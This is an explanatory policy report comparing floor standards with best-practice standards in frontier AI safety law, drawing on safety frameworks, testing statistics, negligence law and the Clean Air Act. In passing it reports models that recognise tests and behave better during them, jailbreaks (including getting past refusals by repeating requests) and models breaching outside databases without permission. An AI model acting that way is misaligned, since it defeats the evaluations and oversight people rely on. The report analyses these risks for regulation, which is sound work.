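# Floor standards and best-practice standards in frontier AI safety rules

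## Frontier AI safety rules and the question of how strict they should be

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws, codes and company policies meant to stop the most capable AI systems from causing mass harm. Companies wrote the first ones for themselves, starting in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The European Union has its AI Act, and several proposals are before Congress. These texts mostly agree on what a developer should do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and lists four duties common to all nine: write a safety plan, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the plan.

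How well a developer has to do these things is much less settled. A law can require a company to guard its models against theft without specifying how difficult theft should be. There are two obvious ways to set that level. A *floor standard* sets a minimum level of safety, based on the protection needed to prevent the harm, below which a developer may not operate, whatever its competitors do. A *best-practice standard* requires a developer to match the safety measures that leading developers or experts use or endorse.

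### What counts as frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems, which is roughly how *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, answering medical questions and drafting contracts, so the definition excludes a system that only recommends videos.

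An earlier definition used danger instead of rank. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed precautions come before anyone knows what a model can do. The two definitions might cover much the same models at one moment and different models later. If the leading companies pull far ahead, an older model that can help a beginner make a pathogen is no longer at the frontier by rank but is as dangerous as before.

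Neither definition is exact enough for a statute, so lawmakers usually count the computation used in training. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10²⁵. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above the higher threshold and about fifteen were between the two. Schuett and colleagues point out that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. They treat the count as a first filter to identify developers who must then do a proper risk assessment.

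### The risks

The rules are about a short list of very large harms. Current US state bills, by CSIS's account, set the bar for a catastrophe at more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the text, or more than $1 billion in damage. (The EU's list is longer and takes in large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.)

Weapons come up in every one of those bills. The fear is that a model could help an untrained person make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), which some thirty governments back, records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Cyberattacks also come up in every bill. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model,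 which the company put on restricted release in April 2026, reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own, and the White House then briefly explored government review of such models before release.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they either cannot stop it or do not notice. It is harder to test for than the other dangers. The 2026 edition of the same survey (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

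Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has so far appeared more in company policies than in statutes. The worry is that it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them, even though it does not kill anyone directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, lists it among the problems the state has yet to deal with.

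### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks, what it does about them and when it will hold a model back. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. To set one, a developer works out how a disaster might happen, picks the ability that would make it possible, and designs tests for that ability. The developer then makes an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice build and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict who can do what with the model, and monitor its use in real time. With the safeguards in place, the developer assesses the remaining risk. Some do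 this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

A threshold sets when stronger safeguards begin, but not how strong they must be. Someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and at present that is usually the developer. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking these decisions before a model is released.

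### One requirement, two wordings

Take the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever copies them has the model, and may be able to remove its safeguards as well: researchers have needed fewer than 100 examples of further training to reverse some of the techniques meant to make a model resist harmful modification. A rule against theft could take the form of a floor:

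> A developer may not keep the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless the developer's security would defeat a well-funded criminal gang.

Or it could take the form of a best-practice requirement:

> A developer must protect its model weights at least as well as the leading developers protect theirs.

An inspector would need quite different information to apply a floor standard than a best-practice standard, even though the two look similar and might sometimes lead to the same security measures. For the floor standard, she has to know what a gang trying to steal the model can do and what harm the stolen model could cause, while for the best-practice standard she has to know what security measures the leading companies have installed.

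If the leading companies all have poor security, a developer can match them, comply fully with the best-practice standard, and still lose its model weights to a criminal gang. If the model is harmless, the floor requires nothing, but the best-practice standard still requires a small developer to buy whatever the leaders bought. The security each standard requires also changes for different reasons. When a leading company improves its security, the best-practice standard requires more of everyone, while the floor stays the same. When criminals get better tools, developers have to spend more to stay above the floor, even if nobody else in the industry has changed anything.

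Floor standards and best-practice standards can each be strict or lax. A floor could require companies to defend against a foreign intelligence service, which could be harder than anything they do today, or only against a casual amateur, which would be trivial.

### Principles and rules

The choice between floor and best-practice standards differs from the older choice between broad principles and specific rules, though the two are easily confused. A principle describes an aim in general terms, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule prescribes particular conduct, such as evaluating the model for dangerous abilities under a named protocol. Both examples come from Schuett and colleagues, who treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt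 better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules as regulators gain expertise.

None of that fixes the level of safety. "Safe and secure" could mean secure enough to prevent a given disaster, or as secure as a good developer would make it. The same gap exists in a duty of care, the broad obligation that Senate negotiators wanted to put on AI companies in a draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described in September. All four combinations are possible, as these made-up wordings for weight security show:

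| | Broad principle | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Floor standard | Make weights secure enough that theft cannot lead to mass casualties. | Keep the weights of any model above the bioweapons threshold on machines with no internet connection. |
| Best-practice standard | Protect weights as a leading developer would. | Within 90 days, adopt every security control that the three largest developers all use. |

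The rule about the internet connection is slightly hard to classify, because a regulator could have written the same words after studying thieves or after copying the best company. It is a floor if the reason to tighten it would be a new method of attack, and a best-practice requirement if the reason would be that the leading companies had moved on to something better.

### Results and procedures

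A requirement can also specify a result that the developer has to achieve, such as keeping risk below a stated limit, or steps that it has to take, such as running tests, letting outsiders examine a model and publishing a report. The four duties that CSIS found everywhere largely require steps.

Floor standards are often about results and best-practice standards about procedures, but not always. For example, "No developer may release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps people make pathogens" is a floor that requires a procedure.

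A best-practice requirement can also specify a result. Developers report how often attackers get past their models' safeguards, so a law could require each company to match the lowest rate that any company reports. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got through about half the time. If the best company's rate had been close to that, a developer could have matched it and still had safeguards that failed about half the time against such attackers. Whether that is tolerable depends on what attackers gain by succeeding, which a comparison between companies does not measure.

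### Voluntary and binding

Whether anyone can enforce a requirement is a separate question from how strict it is. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, though no law compelled them to. A company can also set itself a floor. In the version that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in early 2026, Meta's framework ruled out releasing any model in its "high" risk tier. A legislature, meanwhile, can make best practice compulsory. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to build widely accepted best practices into their frameworks and to meet a set of minimum requirements. Both kinds of standard were in one binding section.

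Public debate tends to focus on enforcement. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The letter leaves open whether those standards should be based on the harm to be prevented or on the best company's conduct.

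The same letter asks Congress for a "strong floor", and Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Both mean that states could pass stronger laws on top of the federal one. This use of "floor" can be confusing because it concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rather than how strict the federal requirements are. A federal act that consisted entirely of best-practice requirements could still let states pass stronger laws.

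### Why the question is open in late 2026

Companies still write most of their own frameworks. California's law, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have followed a similar model. Meanwhile, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, objects that companies decide for themselves "how much protection is enough", and would have federal agencies set hazard levels with matching safeguards, as they do for nuclear sites. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress on December 4: the SAFE AI Act, under which government would set safety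 standards; the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release; and a revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Licensed outside verifiers would decide whether a developer's framework, properly followed, is "adequate for reducing catastrophic risk", and King values the flexibility this leaves as best practices change. Verifiers would still need a benchmark for adequacy, which could be either the size of the harm or the best framework that any company has published.

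## Floor standards: a minimum meant to prevent disasters

To write a floor standard, a lawmaker has to name a harm, decide how much protection against it is enough, and forbid developers to operate with less. A floor has the form *r* ≤ *L*, where *r* is the risk of that harm that a developer creates in a year, and *L* is a limit that is the same for every developer and depends only on how bad the harm would be. Because the limit doesn't depend on other developers' conduct, we can test an ambiguous clause by imagining that every other company halved its safety spending overnight, while the developer's model and the people trying to misuse it stayed the same. If the developer could then legally do less, the clause is not a floor.

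Nobody can measure *r* directly. Floors therefore come in four forms, most of which replace it with something easier to check.

### The four forms

A *limit on the probability of severe harm* states *L* outright. A hypothetical rule might read, "No developer may operate a model that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills over 1,000 people." The developer may use any safeguards it likes if it can show that the risk is within the limit, but showing this is difficult.

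A *capability threshold with required safeguards* replaces the probability with two things that testers can observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, describes one indicator for how dangerous the model is and another for how well the safeguards work. When the model reaches a set level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level of quality, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. In biology, for example, the rule might be that once a model outscores trained virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, its safeguards must withstand a month of attempts by a team of expert attackers to get that help from it. This is a floor only if somebody has worked out that safeguards of that quality keep the risk acceptably low.

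A *ban on specified conduct* forbids all developers from doing a particular thing, such as publishing the weights of any model above the bioweapons threshold. Enforcing it takes little work, since an inspector only has to find out whether the developer did it. But the lawmaker has to think of the conduct in advance, and a ban will usually forbid some harmless cases too.

An *emergency power to stop a model* lets an official order a developer to withdraw a model, or halt its training, when there is evidence that a disaster is close. The minimum may stay vague until somebody uses the power, so a lot depends on who may give the order, what evidence they need and how fast a court can review it. The power also works only while the developer still controls the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open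 Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, permanently lose the ability to withdraw them, and that users can strip out the safeguards.

A single law can combine several of these forms. For example, it could set capability thresholds for the dangers lawmakers foresaw and include an emergency power for the ones they missed.

### The other meaning of "floor"

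Representative Jacobs intends the SAFE AI Act to be a floor in the constitutional sense, meaning a federal minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A ceiling would bar states from going beyond the federal rule.

A federal safety floor can either let states set stricter rules or forbid them to. Federal limits on radiation from nuclear power plants are a safety floor that states may not tighten. Minnesota tried to hold a plant to lower radioactive releases than the federal government required, and a federal appeals court struck down the state's limits in 1971. An AI law could likewise require security good enough to defeat a criminal gang and forbid California from requiring more. From here on, "floor" means a minimum meant to prevent disasters, whether or not states may go beyond it.

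### Why have a floor at all?

The case for floors has four premises. They are best taken separately, because some of them would support other kinds of regulation equally well.

#### Disasters fall on outsiders

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI needs guardrails because innovation can impose "excessive negative externalities on society", meaning costs that fall on people outside the business. These externalities can lead a company to reject safeguards that would benefit society. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Society's expected loss falls from $100 million a year to $10 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss falls only from $10 million a year to $1 million. The safeguard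 would save the company $9 million a year, so a company that considers only its own finances will not spend $50 million on it.

Making the company liable for the damage does not fully solve this, since a bankrupt company cannot pay. This is less of a problem for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than for a small one, and compulsory insurance might also reduce it. The premise is therefore a reason to correct the company's incentives somehow, but not necessarily with a floor.

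#### The least careful developer can cause the disaster

Suppose ten developers each have a model that could cause a given disaster. Nine of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it in a given year, and the tenth has a 1 in 100 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes the disaster that year is about 1.09%. If the nine careful developers all halve their risk, the total falls to 1.04%. If the careless one instead cuts its risk to 1 in 1,000, the total falls to 0.19%. When one failure is enough to cause the disaster, most of the benefit comes from improving the worst developer, which is the one a floor standard targets.

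A floor standard matters only if careless developers can get hold of dangerous capabilities. Some already have models with little protection against misuse. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

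Open-weight models give the best measurements of how soon other companies catch up, although a company that publishes weights is not necessarily careless in other ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models. These lags grow daily until somebody releases a better open model; Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November.

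General ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, and open models appear to lag further behind in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills and found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months before. Earlier in the year, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. It is hard to tell from these results whether the gap is closing, because the two groups use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Some open models may do well on public tests partly because their developers have tuned for them.

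Across the whole range, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a public closed model on January 1 would reach an open-weight model between early March and the end of October. Even that range is uncertain. Raschka notes that the leading labs may reach a given score privately before they release anything, which would make the true lag longer. AISI also warns that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Still, the weaker developers' models can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

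A rule that binds only today's leading companies controls a given capability only for months. A floor can bind anyone whose model reaches the dangerous level, however late. But Kimi and GLM come from Chinese companies, and an American floor that binds Amazon could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. Unless other governments adopt similar floors, an American one mostly gives defenders time to repair their systems with the help of the best closed models.

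#### Competition punishes caution

A leading company that held a model back for three months to finish its safeguards would give up roughly its whole current lead over Kimi, and its lead over its closest rivals with closed models may be even smaller. Suppose two companies can each wait three months or release now. Both would prefer that both wait. But a company that waits alone loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to release now whatever it expects the other to do. If a law makes both wait, neither loses customers to the other by waiting.

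Companies have allowed for this pressure in their own policies. Stelling and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks they reviewed in 2025 both let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Under Anthropic's framework, if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the risk. Each such decision can be reasonable on its own. But if every company measures its risk against a moving baseline, the absolute risk can keep rising without anyone detecting it, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

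Competition sometimes helps, because customers dislike unreliable models and companies copy each other's safety policies as well as their products. But they copy safety policies slowly. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and Meta did not publish one until February 2025, a longer delay than any of the capability lags above.

The competition argument supports binding rules in general. A compulsory best-practice standard would also stop a single company from gaining an advantage by cutting corners, though it would not stop the leading companies from cutting corners together.

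#### A narrow rule leaves methods free

Under a floor standard against bioweapons, developers can choose how to prevent them. One company might remove the relevant biology from its training data, a second might train the model to refuse and watch for suspicious users, and a third might offer the full model only to laboratories it has vetted. If someone invents a cheaper method, a company can switch to it without waiting for the law to change.

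This is a good argument for limits on probability. It is weaker for a threshold rule that lists required safeguards, and it hardly applies to a ban. A regulator can also let companies choose their own methods only if it can measure whether those methods work.

### Can anyone measure whether a developer is above the floor?

Suppose testers make *n* attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

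(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is very nearly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no failure of the safeguards | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million |

To show that safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the safeguards fail once, it needs about 47,000 trials in total. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially low for a widely used product, because if users make a million harmful requests a year, a hundred of them could still succeed.

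Developers can afford to run enough trials for some dangers. AISI paid roughly $85 for each long run of a simulated network attack with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, so 30,000 such runs would cost about $2.6 million, which a large developer can easily afford. Other dangers are much harder to test in bulk. A single trial might require watching an untrained volunteer try to follow a model's advice in a laboratory for several weeks, and it would be impractical to run 30,000 of those.

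Engineers in other industries meet much lower limits on failure rates without running so many tests. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Showing this directly would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, so engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts. AI developers cannot yet do this confidently because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, many AI safeguards are recent and some have no record of use in real conditions.

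#### Why the trials are not independent

The bigger trouble is with the assumption behind the arithmetic, that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use.

A tester might write 300 different attacks and reword each one 100 times, for a total of 30,000 trials. If rewording makes no difference to whether an attack works, the tester has effectively run only 300 trials, and the upper bound on the safeguard's failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real attackers also don't pick attacks at random. They learn from each refusal, search for a method that works, and then reuse it or sell it. A safeguard that fails against one attack in 10,000 may fail every time once people know which attack that is.

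An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still succeed by repeating them. If a safeguard fails 1 in 10,000 times, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's testers got past refusals from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro by repeating the request a few times.

A different problem arises if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better during tests. All 30,000 clean results may then have the same cause. They would be closer to one observation repeated 30,000 times, and would provide very little evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Running more trials in the same setting does not help. Bengio and colleagues add that the results of adversarial testing depend on who does the testing, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use, and that failing to find a risk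 does not show that the risk is low.

These problems have partial solutions. A regulator can require safeguards to withstand a level of effort instead of meeting a set rate, for instance that twenty skilled attackers with full knowledge of the safeguards fail to break them in three months. This tests the safeguards against people who adapt, though it gives no probability. Testers can copy real traffic to make tests harder for a model to recognise. A regulator can also choose a floor that needs less measurement, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights, since checking whether a company has published them takes no statistics. But somebody still has to decide which models the ban covers, and that decision usually rests on a capability test that the model might recognise.

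### Numerical risk limits

Several researchers have proposed that AI companies set explicit numerical limits on risk. Stelling and colleagues based their review on a scheme that Campos and colleagues published in 2025. Under this scheme, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then determines which safeguards it needs to stay within that limit.

Suppose a developer works backwards from a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack that depended on the model. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year to use the model for such an attack, and think each would have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding with the model's full help. Without safeguards, that comes to an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year, a thousand times the limit. The safeguards may therefore let through no more than one attempt in 1,000, which takes about 3,000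 clean trials to show. This requirement depends directly on a guess about the number of attempts. If there are really a hundred a year, the safeguards may let through only one in 10,000, and the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials.

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed in 2025 contained a limit of this kind. OpenAI's came fairly close on severity. It counted a harm as severe if thousands of people died or suffered grave injuries, or if economic losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars, but it didn't specify what probability of such harm the company would accept. xAI's set a lower threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, also without a probability. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them.

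Part of the explanation is that companies lack the information they need. A capability test shows what a model could help someone do. To estimate the probability of a disaster, a company also needs to know how many people would try to cause one, how skilled they are and what else stands in their way. Ten of the twelve companies did little or nothing to track such outside factors. There is also no long record of AI disasters to check an estimate against.

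Other reasons have more to do with incentives. Publishing a number exposes a company to legal risk if it later exceeds that number. It also forces the company to say how many deaths it would risk for its product. No company wants to say this, and arguably no company has the standing to decide it. Some researchers want the public to help set the limits, for example through panels drawn from different groups. None of the frameworks described a process for getting outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

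Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for setting an explicit limit even when the number is this uncertain. A company without an explicit limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see or dispute that level. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when the company later relaxes it. Both reasons hold even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, although the number is then more useful for showing the company's reasoning than for proving that a particular model is safe.

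### Other objections

#### The minimum becomes the maximum

Once a company has passed inspection, its managers can cite that result to refuse a safety team that wants to do more, and a court might treat compliance as evidence that the company took reasonable care. A floor could therefore lead careful companies to do less, even as it improves safety at careless ones.

This is tolerable if lawmakers have put the floor in the right place, since the floor is then by definition enough protection against the named harm. The objection also assumes that companies would keep improving without a floor, and sometimes they do not. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that the company released a model in July 2025 that exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The objection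 is valid when the floor is too low, particularly if the same law stops states from asking for more or protects compliant companies from being sued.

#### The bar is too low

Lawmakers depend on companies for much of what they know about safeguards, and companies have an interest in describing their current practice as the most that anyone could reasonably do. If a legislature accepts that description, the floor it sets only writes existing industry practice into law. A floor can also define disaster too narrowly. Some US texts define catastrophe as an incident with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a floor limited to such incidents does not address an attack that kills thirty people.

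A low floor is at least easy to criticise, because anyone can compare the level of protection it requires with the harm it is meant to prevent. If the floor is a list of approved locks and passwords, it becomes outdated as thieves improve. It is safer for the standard to name the attacker that the security must defeat, provided a regulator keeps track of what that attacker can do.

#### Intervention comes too late

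A threshold rule takes effect only after a model has the dangerous ability. By then thieves may have copied the weights, or the developer may have been using the model internally for months. If the developer publishes the weights before anyone notices the ability, no later order can recall them.

The usual reply is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer needs six months to build the required safeguards and produces a noticeably stronger model every three months. The trigger has to come at least two models early, plus some margin because abilities can appear without warning. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to cover development as well as release, and suggested that stricter standards could require developers to assess risks before training and avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

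An early trigger unnecessarily delays some models that would never have become dangerous. How early to set it depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can shut off access within hours of finding a problem, so a regulator can set the trigger later for that model. For open weights, the whole floor has to apply before publication.

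## Best-practice standards: doing what the leading companies do

Setting a floor standard requires working out how much protection would prevent a disaster, and the measurements for that are still poor. A best-practice standard avoids this problem by replacing the fixed limit *L* with one that depends on what others do and know.

### Four benchmarks

People use "best practice" for at least four benchmarks. *Industry custom* is what developers ordinarily do, good or bad. *Expert consensus* is what qualified people agree developers should do, even if few do it yet. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* similarly describes standards as a "mutually agreed upon articulation" of what counts as safe and secure enough. The *best performer* is the developer with the best results on some measure. The *state of the art* is the most advanced method available, which may exist only in a university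 laboratory.

Suppose one team of testers tries to jailbreak the models of eight developers, that is, to get help that the safeguards are supposed to block. The testers succeed at rates of 1, 2, 4, 8, 20, 40, 50 and 60%. A panel of experts has recommended a rate no higher than 5%, a university laboratory has demonstrated a method that achieves 0.5%, and preventing a disaster would require a rate of 0.1%.

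| Benchmark | Highest rate allowed | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Developers already complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry custom (average of all eight) | about 23% | 231 | 5 |
| Average of the best five | 7% | 70 | 3 |
| Expert consensus | 5% | 50 | 3 |
| Best performer | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| State of the art | 0.5% | 5 | 0 |
| Floor standard | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

A law that just says "best practice" could mean almost any of the first five rows. Even "custom" is ambiguous, because it could mean the average or the median. Three bad developers pull the average up to 23%, while the median is only 14%, so the developer at 20% would comply if the law meant the average but not if it meant the median.

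The best performer still lets through ten times as many attacks as the floor allows. Comparing the eight companies would not reveal this, because the 0.1% floor comes from an estimate of the attackers and the harm. A best-performer rule can also be too strict. If a rate of 10% were enough to prevent a disaster, the rule would still make the developers at 2, 4 and 8% pay for unnecessary improvements.

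### The T.J. Hooper

American courts have long had to decide whether a company avoids liability if it did what everyone else in its industry did. The best-known answer comes from a case about two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The masters of some other tows heard the forecasts and took shelter in Delaware Bay.

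The tugs' owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. The trial judge thought that carrying one was already close to universal. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand disagreed, since only one line supplied radios to its tugs and the rest left it to their crews. But he still held the owners liable, because a radio cost little and gave a great deal of protection. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must have the last word.

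So matching industry custom does not protect a company from a negligence claim, but that does not mean the company has to match the best performer. Hand compared the cost of the precaution with the harm it would prevent, and in a 1947 case he wrote the comparison as a formula. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss. (This *L* is not the limit *L* in a floor.) Under this test, an AI company that refused to spend $50 million a year to remove $90 million of expected loss would be negligent even if no competitor had bought the safeguard.

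One tug line did supply radios, which made it hard to argue that radios were impractical on a tug. Similarly, if an AI company's rivals already use a safety measure, the company could find it hard to argue in court that the measure is impractical.

Negligence law is a slow way to set safety levels in advance. The appeal court ruled more than four years after the barges sank, while frontier AI companies now replace their models every few months. Courts have also made exceptions, traditionally letting doctors' customs define reasonable care in medicine on the grounds that judges and juries know too little to second-guess the profession. An AI company could ask for the same treatment.

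### The Clean Air Act

US air pollution law uses a more mechanical method, which a regulator applies before anyone gets hurt. The 1970 Clean Air Act set a floor standard by telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". This worked badly because nobody could name a safe dose for many pollutants that cause cancer, and in twenty years the agency set limits for only seven. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told the agency to start from what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

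Section 112(d)(3) of the Act now sets the least that the agency may require for each category of plant (the statute's word for a plant is a "source"):

- If the category has 30 or more existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the agency has emissions data.
- If it has fewer than 30, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing five.
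- A new source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source.

Environmental lawyers call this minimum the "MACT floor", after "maximum achievable control technology". In this report's terms it is a best-practice standard, because it would be looser if other plants were dirtier. The agency may not weaken it to save plants money, though it considers cost when deciding whether to set a stricter limit. Within eight years it must also check whether the remaining emissions endanger people, and tighten the limit if they do. Congress kept the assessment of harm but moved it after the first limit, so that not knowing the safe dose would no longer delay regulation.

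The five-source rule gives a limit of 7% for the eight AI developers. That is much stricter than the average of all eight, but five is a large share of a small industry. If the developers at 2, 4 and 8% merged with others or gave up, the remaining five would have rates of 1, 20, 40, 50 and 60%, and the limit would rise to about 34%. The law would become almost five times more lenient, even though the best company was as good as ever and attackers were no weaker. When an industry has five companies or fewer, this method makes the industry's average practice the legal standard.

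A regulator could instead base the limit on the best 12% of companies. With eight companies, that means one company, and the limit would be 1%. That company's engineering decisions, or an error in measuring their results, would then determine every company's obligations.

The method's definition of a "source" and its rules for measurement are also hard to apply to AI. A source is a plant, and one firm may own dozens. In AI, a source could be a company or a single model. If it were a model, a firm with five well-protected models could fill all the top places. A new model might also count as a new source and have to match the best performer immediately. Because companies replace models so quickly, nearly every model in use would soon be under the 1% rule. The EPA also specifies how plants must measure their emissions. Without a common test for jailbreaks, a developer could report a low rate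 by hiring weak testers.

### How good is the best current practice?

A best-practice rule is only as good as the practices it copies. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas. They took the criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking, and scored each practice from 0% if the framework didn't mention it to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

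The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The reviewers then built a composite from the highest score any company got on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best single company | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks (security and safeguards) | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
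| Analysis of risks (limits and thresholds) | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

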